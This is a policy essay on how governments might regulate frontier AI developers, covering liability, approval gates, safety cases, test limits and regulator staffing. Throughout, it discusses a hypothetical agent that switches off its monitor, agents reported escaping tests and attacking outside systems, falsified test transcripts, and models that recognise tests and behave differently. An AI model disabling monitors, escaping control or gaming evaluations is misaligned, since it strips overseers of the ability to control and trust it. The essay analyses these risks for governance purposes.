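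The next two factors favour regulation. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that this can be true even of large companies, and cites strong evidence of the effect from studies of environmental liability. It adds that such a company won't buy insurance voluntarily, because it would be paying to cover losses it would never bear. As for lawsuits, *Catastrophic Liability* points out that courts sometimes cannot establish what caused an injury even in controlled medical settings. *Certified Safe* (2024), which makes the case for approval, argues that AI's possible harms are too unpredictable for liability to make developers bear the full risk.

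Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only when somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to check everyone. The difference is small here because there are only a handful of frontier developers to check.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the first three factors into a formula. The best level of spending on care, x, is the one that minimises

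x + p(x) × h

where p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm it would do. A company that faces only liability minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that somebody sues it, y is the value of its assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets.

Suppose an accident would kill 100,000 people, a loss valued at $1 trillion. The developer has assets of $300 billion and a 50% chance of not being sued, so it behaves as if the harm were $150 billion. Cutting the yearly chance of the accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 is worth $500 million to society but only $75 million to the developer. It would leave out the $200 million monitor, even though the benefit to society is two and a half times the cost.

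Regulation, by contrast, fails in this model because the regulator can't see how much harm each company might do. It therefore sets one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Regulation still does better than liability when companies can't pay damages, may escape suit, or are much alike, as frontier developers are. Using both is usually best. The standard can then be lower than under regulation alone, because the threat of liability leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires. But liability adds nothing if it is so weak that no company exceeds the standard.

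For frontier developers, the case for relying on liability weakens as the harm grows. If an agent steals customers' data, the developer can pay and investigators can probably trace the attack, so the developer's better knowledge is a good reason to rely on liability. If an agent kills 100,000 people, the developer's knowledge is just as good, but its incentive to use it is far too weak. Prevention then has to depend mainly on regulation, even though the regulator knows less than the company. A safety case reduces this problem because the developer has to write down what it knows and propose safeguards for its own model, and the regulator does not need a uniform standard.

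### Training, internal use or release

The acceptance regime checks the model before release, but by then the developer's staff may have used it for months. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. They may also let a model change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that internal models run with fewer safety constraints and get less testing, though it acknowledges that outsiders can only speculate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test, which a check at release would not have covered.

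| Gate | What the regulator can examine | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Plans, security, conditions for stopping | The finished model's abilities and flaws |
| Before internal use | First test results, isolation, monitoring | Later changes, misuse by customers |
| Before release | Full test results, safeguards for customers | Accidents and thefts in the preceding months |

Requiring approval before training would not have settled the argument over the second monitor, because nobody knew then that the model would switch off the first. A regulator could still use the approval stage to check plans. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a campaign group's proposal for Britain, would require a licence to train any model above 10^25 operations, and applicants would have to explain how they would shut down a dangerous system. A lighter version would copy the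 offshore design notification, which the regulator can comment on but cannot refuse.

Acceptance is most useful before internal use, when the first tests have exposed the weakness and the agents have not yet started work. But it is hard to say when internal use begins. California and New York require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A developer can go from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily without anyone formally deciding to deploy it.

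Kwon and Casper describe two kinds of trigger. One depends on what the model does, for example whether it has access to sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards. This follows the risk closely, but the regulator has to trust the developer's description. The other is a mechanical limit, such as the total computing power spent on running the model, which is easier to verify but may not match the danger. A law could use both and apply whichever comes first. It might require acceptance before a model can change the company's code or start a training run without a person approving each step, or before the total computing power spent on running it passes a fixed limit.

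Regulators would also have trouble noticing a breach, because a model that only employees use generates no customer complaints or outside research. Senator Hawley's 2025 bill would let officials demand code and weights, but Kwon and Casper point out that officials would first have to know which company to ask. New York's law requires large developers to register every two years, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. To enforce approval before internal use, a regulator would therefore need someone inside the company. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators who have access like an employee's.

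Delay at this point slows developers' own research, because they use their newest models to speed it up. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Two weeks is long enough to read a safety case but not to repeat months of testing. Assessors could meet such a deadline only if they had followed the model since training.

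### Which changes need a new case

An offshore operator must submit a revised safety case before making a material change, which works because platforms change slowly. An AI developer may update its model every week. Requiring the regulator to accept a revised safety case for every update would stop development, but if the regulator accepted only the first one, it would soon describe a model the developer had since replaced.

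Current AI laws largely let the developer decide which changes to a model count as material. The EU's code of practice calls for an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has gained new tools or more computing power for each task. The developer must reassess when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the change has "materially undermined" its earlier argument. California and New York let each developer write its own criteria. Kwon and Casper object that a developer could call every small change immaterial even as the changes together transform the model.

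The remedy is to measure change from the last version the regulator accepted. Suppose a developer must submit a new case when its model's score on a hacking test rises by 10%, and each weekly update raises the score by 1%. If the developer compares each version with the previous week's, it never has to submit a new case, although the score rises by 68% in a year. Comparing each version with the accepted one would require a new case in the tenth week. When a developer adapts one model into several, it should measure each of them against the original baseline.

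Test scores alone are not enough. Removing the second monitor would increase the risk without making the model any more capable. The rules might look like this:

| Change | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Removing or weakening a safeguard in the accepted case | Wait for acceptance |
| Giving the model significant new tools or permissions | Wait for acceptance |
| Raising capability by more than a set margin above the accepted version | Wait for acceptance |
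| Discovering evidence that contradicts the case | Tell the regulator at once and review the case |
| Strengthening a safeguard | Go ahead and notify the regulator |
| Any other update | Record it in a log that inspectors can read |

Similarly, under ControlAI's proposal, a company that builds an application on a licensed model would get automatic approval if the application does not significantly raise the model's capabilities.

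Training compute would be a poor measure of change. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics by spending longer on each question. They also ask whether the compute total should include failed training runs or the compute used to generate training data. Capability tests avoid those questions, though the regulator would need to keep some of the tests secret.

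### Approval as a shield in court

If the regulator accepts the argument for leaving out the second monitor and an agent then causes a disaster, the developer will tell the court that government experts examined the omission and agreed to it.

Some proposals would turn this into a formal defence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers that join a private oversight scheme from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. In a weaker version, courts would presume that the developer had acted properly unless the victim showed otherwise. The full protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so victims could still sue if an agent escaped while the developer was using it.

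The economic case for a shield against lawsuits is respectable. Schwartzstein and Shleifer modelled courts and regulators that both make mistakes about whether a company needs to take precautions. They found that letting regulation block lawsuits may be efficient when the social benefits of an activity exceed the expected harm from too few precautions. Without protection, a company might abandon a useful activity for fear of a mistaken verdict. This argument is stronger for a useful model with modest risks than for one that could kill thousands of people.

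In Shavell's formula, a complete shield cuts q to zero, so liability no longer gives anyone a reason to exceed the regulator's standard. If a cheaper monitor came on the market a month after acceptance, a shielded developer could ignore it until the next review. Amodei also opposes a shield. He wants regulation in addition to liability, and says that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

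Even without a formal shield, a judge deciding whether a safeguard was reasonably practicable will probably give some weight to a specialist regulator's view. The law could limit this by letting a developer rely on the regulator's acceptance only for facts the developer disclosed. Acceptance would count in the developer's favour if it had disclosed in its safety case that the model switches off its monitor in one long task out of 50, but not if it had claimed only that monitoring was robust. Developers would then have a reason to look for weaknesses and report them.

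Ritchie would deal with the fear of disclosure differently, by keeping Britain's testing institute separate from any regulator and strictly limiting what the two share with each other. Companies might then be more open with the testers, but the regulator would lose some of the best evidence for judging a safety case.

Approval may also shift responsibility in people's minds, as the Robens committee feared and the survey of offshore workers suggested. The law can keep the duty on the developer and require a named executive to sign its reasons for rejecting any safeguard. But after an accident the public would still blame a regulator that had accepted the case, and officials who expect that blame may demand safeguards whose cost is grossly disproportionate.

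### Mixed designs

A law can require the regulator to accept some things in advance and check others through reports or inspection. For example, the regulator could accept the developer's safety management system (its procedures for testing, monitoring and deciding on safeguards) and then examine a report on each model without delaying its release.

This fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that regulation should cover companies instead of individual models. They suggest a trigger such as annual spending on AI research, which would cover perhaps five to ten American companies and would apply to the start-up that spends $2 billion and earns $100 million. Regulating companies would also address dangers that no test of a model reveals, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems.

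How well this works depends on what the accepted system requires. If it barred agents from running unless monitoring caught 99% of attempts to disable that monitoring, the developer could not release this model without fixing the weakness, and an inspector could prove a breach from the test results alone. If the system only required managers to consider further safeguards, they could consider the second monitor, reject it and release the model before anyone read the report.

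A general duty backed by stop orders needs less paperwork and can cover internal use from the first day. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles under close oversight and adding specific rules over time, on the grounds that safety practices are still immature and that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. But the paper also recommends that governments urgently build up regulators' capacity. An inspector could stop the agents on the same day they learned about the disabled monitor, but could not act without finding out about it.

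Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would give the government power to stop or discourage the deployment of models at serious risk of causing a catastrophe. If the law defined deployment as release to customers, the agents could keep working inside the company.

The remaining option is to require approval only above a capability threshold, so that assessors review only the most dangerous models. Anthropic's June framework defines its scope partly in this way, covering models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks and adding revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. Someone has to measure a model's capability before anyone knows whether it needs approval, and a developer that wants to avoid approval may not test thoroughly. A threshold for dangerous skills can also miss a failure of control, because this model might score too low on hacking to need approval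 and still switch off its monitor.

| Design | When the developer must justify omitting the second monitor | How it might avoid doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted management system, examined reports | Before release if the system sets a firm standard, otherwise in the report | By promising only to consider safeguards |
| General duty with stop orders | When an inspector asks | By keeping the weakness quiet |
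| Approval above a capability threshold | Before internal use or release, if the model qualifies | By scoring below the threshold |

The three designs can be combined, since each covers a gap in the others. The general duty and stop orders would apply to everything the developer does, and the regulator would accept its management system once and review it periodically. The developer would need approval before internal use only for a model that was much more capable than the last accepted one, or that had defeated its own monitoring. For such a model, it would have to defend its figure of 1 in 10,000 before the agents started work. Its routine weekly updates would need only a log entry.

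## The knowledge and staff each model would need

An assessor who makes the developer defend its figure of 1 in 10,000 also has to judge its defence. For an oil platform, the assessor can draw on decades of accident records and engineering standards. Nobody has comparable records for AI models that switch off their monitors, so even a well-staffed AI regulator could make poor decisions.

### Can anyone judge an AI safety case?

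*Safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that an AI safety case have four parts: a safety objective, an argument that the model meets it, evidence for the argument, and the conditions under which the argument holds. In the paper's example, the objective was a chance of less than 1 in 10 million a year that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people.

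A developer could argue that its model cannot cause serious harm, that controls would stop it, that it reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have checked it. Only the first argument had reasonably established methods in 2024, and the researchers expected it to fail as models became more capable. It has already largely failed for hacking, since agents have broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers. Developers of such models have to rely on the other arguments.

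*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, published in March 2026 by three researchers at the University of York, found serious faults in the safety cases that AI researchers had sketched by then. Most of the sketches covered only the decision to release a model. The York researchers compared this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout the design, not just because test planes don't crash. In one sketch, the claim that a model posed no risk of new cyberattacks rested directly on test results, with no argument for why those results were enough.

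The York researchers also found no agreement on which hazards a case must cover. Some AI researchers count only harms such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. By that definition, it is unclear whether a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard before it has done harm on that scale. Carmakers can derive specific requirements from an industry safety standard, but frontier developers have no equivalent. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a similar criticism in November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk.

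A regulator could fix much of this by publishing a list of hazards and making developers start their safety cases before training. But better-organised safety cases would still need evidence. The York researchers' own example covers deceptive models and weapons from development until after release, but its evidence comes from published research rather than tests on a particular model. Britain's AI Security Institute said in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

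### When a model recognises the test

Even honest test results support only limited conclusions. If a model fails a fraction p of tasks, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is 3. After n tests without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/n. To show at that confidence level that a model switches off its monitor in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, the developer needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure.

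A developer can run that many tasks, but it cannot test directly for a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, because that would take 30 million years of operation without a disaster. It has to estimate the risk from smaller claims, such as how often a model tries to escape and how often the controls stop it, and the result depends on assumptions about how to combine them.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* warned that models might change their behaviour to pass tests. If a model recognises 99% of its tests and behaves well in all of those, only 300 of the 30,000 clean results are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and they show only that its failure rate there is below 1 in 100. The assessor won't know what share of the tests the model recognised, and running more tests of the same kind won't reveal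 it.

The falsified transcripts in OpenAI's hacking test showed that this is already a practical problem. Evidence from inside a model about how it reaches its decisions would be harder to fake. The 2024 paper predicted that safety cases would increasingly rely on such evidence, but even developers did not understand their models well enough for that at the time.

### What a regulator could judge now

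A regulator could still judge a good deal about a developer, as this rough assessment suggests:

| Question | Evidence available | Can a regulator judge it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its own safety procedures? | Dated records, interviews | Yes |
| Does it notice and report incidents? | Logs, drills, past incidents | Yes |
| Are its weights and test environments secure? | Attempts by hired hackers to break in or out | Mostly |
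| Does a monitor catch known kinds of misbehaviour? | Planted examples | Yes, for the kinds tested |
| Could the model help someone make a weapon? | Capability tests, trials with experts | Partly |
| Will the model behave well when it does not expect a test? | Little that is reliable | No |
| What is the yearly chance of a catastrophe? | Experts' estimates, which differ widely | No |

A regulator can sometimes apply the reasonable-practicability test without the missing answers. In the example of the second monitor, the regulator can't check the figure of 1 in 10,000, but it can plant 1,000 attempts to disable monitoring and count how many the second monitor catches that the first missed. It can also find out what the second monitor costs and whether rival developers use one. If the second monitor is cheap and catches most of the attempts the first missed, the regulator has a good case for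 requiring it.

Recognised good practice would make these decisions easier, as it does for HSE. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that rapid progress has outpaced several practices used to manage risk, especially now that risks appear during development. The institute plans to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements.

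Under an acceptance regime, a regulator must decide whether to accept a model even when nobody can answer some of the questions about its safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* takes the view that developers should not deploy sufficiently advanced systems until someone can make an adequate case for them. Ignorance is then a reason to refuse acceptance, and a regulator can start work before the science improves. This is reasonable if the possible harm is large enough. But a regulator that followed it strictly might have to refuse every model above a certain capability, which amounts to a moratorium. Parliament or Congress should decide openly whether to impose one, instead of leaving the decision to assessors.

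An official who examines a report without approving it can ask for better evidence without deciding whether the model is safe enough. Under a general duty, an inspector needs to know enough to identify a specific measure the company should have taken. Both tasks are easier than declaring a model safe enough, but a dangerous model may stay in use while the dispute continues.

### How many assessors?

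A simple formula gives the staff needed:

assessors = submissions × person-days each ÷ working days in a year ÷ share of time available

The inputs below are assumptions. Fifteen developers each submit four models a year, making 60 submissions, as in the estimate for the EU's AI Office. An assessor works 200 days a year, spending 160 of them (80%) on cases and the other 40 on training, guidance and appeals. Each assessor costs $350,000 a year, including overheads.

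| | Acceptance | Examined report | General duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed work | 60 safety cases at 400 days each | 60 reports at 100 days each, plus 5,000 days of inspection | 3 investigations at 1,500 days each |
| Total person-days | 24,000 | 11,000 | 4,500 |
| Staff | 150 | 69 | 28 |
| Yearly cost | $53 million | $24 million | $10 million |

Four hundred days is eight people for ten weeks, long enough to repeat the developer's main tests and run some new ones. One hundred days is four people for five weeks, somewhat more than the 500 hours assumed for the AI Office. The 5,000 inspection days would keep about two inspectors at each developer all year. An investigation of 1,500 days would take nine or ten people a year.

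The acceptance figure covers only the decision. Adding the same 5,000 days of inspection, to check that developers do what they promise in their safety cases, raises the total to 181 people and about $63 million.

HSE's early offshore work suggests that 400 days is generous. HSE had 108 inspectors in 1992. If they had worked only on the 225 safety cases for two years, at 160 days a year, they could have spent about 150 days on each. The limit may have been higher because HSE was hiring throughout, but its inspectors also had other duties. However, they were assessing a familiar technology and didn't have to invent their own tests. At 150 days per case, an AI regulator would need 56 assessors for its acceptance decisions instead of 150.

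The cost per person is easier to check. The FDA's drug review cost about $341,000 per full-time employee in 2025, very close to the assumption. At HSE's offshore rate of £332 an hour, an assessor who billed 160 days a year of seven and a half hours each would bring in about £398,000, or $535,000. At that rate, 150 assessors would cost $80 million a year. None of these totals includes the computing power needed to test models, which could be a large extra expense.

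The general duty looks cheap to enforce partly because the regulator would leave so much unexamined. With three investigations a year among 15 developers, each developer has a 20% chance of being investigated in a given year. If 25% of investigations end in a fine, as assumed earlier, the yearly chance of a fine is 5%. That is well below the roughly 13% needed to make the $200 million safeguard worth buying.

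To reach 13%, the regulator would need about eight investigations a year and 75 staff, slightly more than it would need to examine every report. A general duty therefore saves staff mainly when the regulator accepts weak deterrence, or when it can use incidents and information from whistleblowers to choose what to investigate.

### Faster releases and longer queues

A developer may release more than four models a year. In November 2026, Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, a developer would release about 30 models a year.

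| Releases | Models a year | Staff: acceptance | Staff: examined report | Staff: general duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 developers, 4 models each | 20 | 50 | 23 | 9 |
| 15 developers, 4 models each | 60 | 150 | 69 | 28 |
| 15 developers, one of them at Google's pace | 86 | 215 | 85 | 28 |
| 15 developers, all at Google's pace | 450 | 1,125 | 313 | 28 |

The figures for five developers assume a third as many inspection days and investigations. The number of staff needed for acceptance rises in proportion to the number of models, so the rule for what counts as a new model matters as much as the budget. If only one release in four differed enough from the last accepted version to need a new case, a developer at Google's pace would submit seven or eight cases a year instead of 30. Enforcing the general duty would need no extra staff if releases became more frequent, but inspectors would examine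 a smaller share of releases.

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, shows what happens when the staff do not keep up. In a steady system,

backlog = arrival rate × waiting time

where the backlog includes every case that the regulator has received and not decided. Under the assumptions above, the 150 assessors form the equivalent of 15 full-time teams of eight. Each team spends 50 working days on a case, a quarter of its year. With 60 cases arriving a year and a quarter of a year for each, 60 × 0.25 = 15 cases are open at any time, one for each team.

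That leaves no spare capacity. If 20 models arrive in the same week, perhaps because rivals are racing to match each other, five of them wait three months before review starts. Outsiders can also use the formula to check a regulator's promises. If a regulator reports 40 open cases and decides 60 a year, the average wait is about eight months, whatever its official target.

A lasting shortage is much worse. Suppose one developer speeds up to Google's pace, so that 86 models arrive each year, but the regulator can still decide only 60. After a year, 26 cases are waiting for a team. The next developer to apply waits about five months for its assessment to begin and another three for it to finish. By then, a company at Google's pace would have about 20 newer models. The regulator needs 65 more assessors to stop the queue from growing, and another 65 for a year to clear it. The Building Safety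 Regulator fell behind in much the same way.

Queues do less immediate harm when developers can release their models without waiting. But a report that goes unread for eight months may describe a model that customers no longer use.

### What CAISI and the AI Security Institute can afford

CAISI is far too small for an acceptance regime. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). (The office of Representative Lori Trahan gives a figure of $15 million.) If all the money went on staff at the assumed cost, these budgets would pay for:

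| Budget | Amount a year | People at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | $10 million | 29 |
| CAISI under a House bill, 2027 to 2032 | $20 million | 57 |
| CAISI under the larger funding proposals | $100 million | 286 |
| AI Security Institute | About $80 million | 229 |

CAISI's present budget would cover three investigations a year. The $20 million in the House bill, which a committee approved unanimously in June, could pay for assessing 20 models a year from five developers, with little left for inspection or computing power. With $100 million, CAISI could assess 60 models, inspect the developers and have about $37 million left for computing and other costs. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed that sum but withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts CAISI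 may hire. If that cap stays low, CAISI will not be able to hire more assessors even with extra money.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then the head of CAISI's parent institute has also run CAISI. It has lost other staff and stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Some people think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money, but CAISI currently lacks the stable leadership and published reasons that a regulator needs if it can refuse to approve models.

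The AI Security Institute is better placed than CAISI. Its annual budget, the source of the $80 million in the table, is about eight times CAISI's, although part of it goes to research and computing. The British government promised the institute another £120 million in October, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts this to $161 million. Spread over four years, the money would raise the institute's annual budget by about half.

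The institute could probably afford to assess 60 models a year, but it has no power to require access to them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and notes that it relies on developers' goodwill for access. The MPs' committee also warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that the institute lacks, but its safety unit has just over 40 people, fewer than the 69 estimated for examining reports.

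### Finding the people

Paying staff is the easier part of the problem, because fees on developers could cover even much higher salaries. But there may not be enough qualified people, and a regulator that raises its pay may just start a bidding war with the companies it oversees, as the London Fire Brigade found with fire engineers.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the AI Security Institute has recruited leading technical staff for less than companies pay. Access to unreleased models and interesting research probably helps. A regulator whose assessors spent all their time reading safety cases against a deadline might find recruitment harder. It would therefore be sensible to let assessors spend part of the year on research, even though that leaves less time for cases.

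Many assessors also do not need to be AI researchers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* calls for AI specialists to work more closely with safety engineers, who know how to find gaps in an argument. Security experts and accident investigators could do much of the remaining work. If three people in each team of eight had to understand frontier models in depth, the regulator would need about 56 such specialists instead of 150.

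Developers could supply some of these staff by seconding engineers to the regulator for a year, which would quickly bring in recent knowledge. These engineers would have a conflict of interest, because they would be judging either a future employer or its competitors. They could help design tests and train permanent staff, but they should not decide cases. Even then, they would return to their companies knowing how the regulator's tests work. Sending the regulator's own staff to work inside developers avoids part of this problem, provided they do not stay long enough to adopt the company's view.

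Private auditors would reduce the number of officials needed, but not the number of experts. If auditors did 300 of the 400 days of work on each case, the regulator would need only 38 people, but the auditors would need 113, and both would recruit from the same small group of experts. Officials would also have to spend part of their 100 days repeating some of the auditors' tests. However, auditors can pay more and hire faster than most governments, which is an advantage in the first few years.

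AI could save more labour than any of these measures. Assessors could use it to search millions of lines of test records, rerun experiments and compare a new safety case with the last one. Suppose reading and testing make up 60% of the work and AI cuts that part by four-fifths. Each case would then take 208 days instead of 400, and the regulator would need 78 assessors instead of 150. But developers will use AI too, and may submit safety cases so long that much of the saving disappears.

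The danger is that assessors will also let the AI make the judgement. If they accept a model because another AI system has found it safe, they are relying on one of the arguments that *Safety cases for frontier AI* described as least developed. An assessor model may share the blind spots of the model it is checking, especially if the same company trained both. The regulator would also need a supply of models that does not depend on donations from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to provide up to £200 million of AI credits for Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory. A similar gift to a regulator would leave it dependent on companies whose products it might have to refuse.

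AI is safest for work that people can check, such as finding a contradiction between a safety case and the test logs. Before relying on AI for other work, a regulator could plant known flaws in old safety cases and count how many the AI finds. The regulator should run the same trial on its human assessors, since nobody yet knows how many flaws they would miss.
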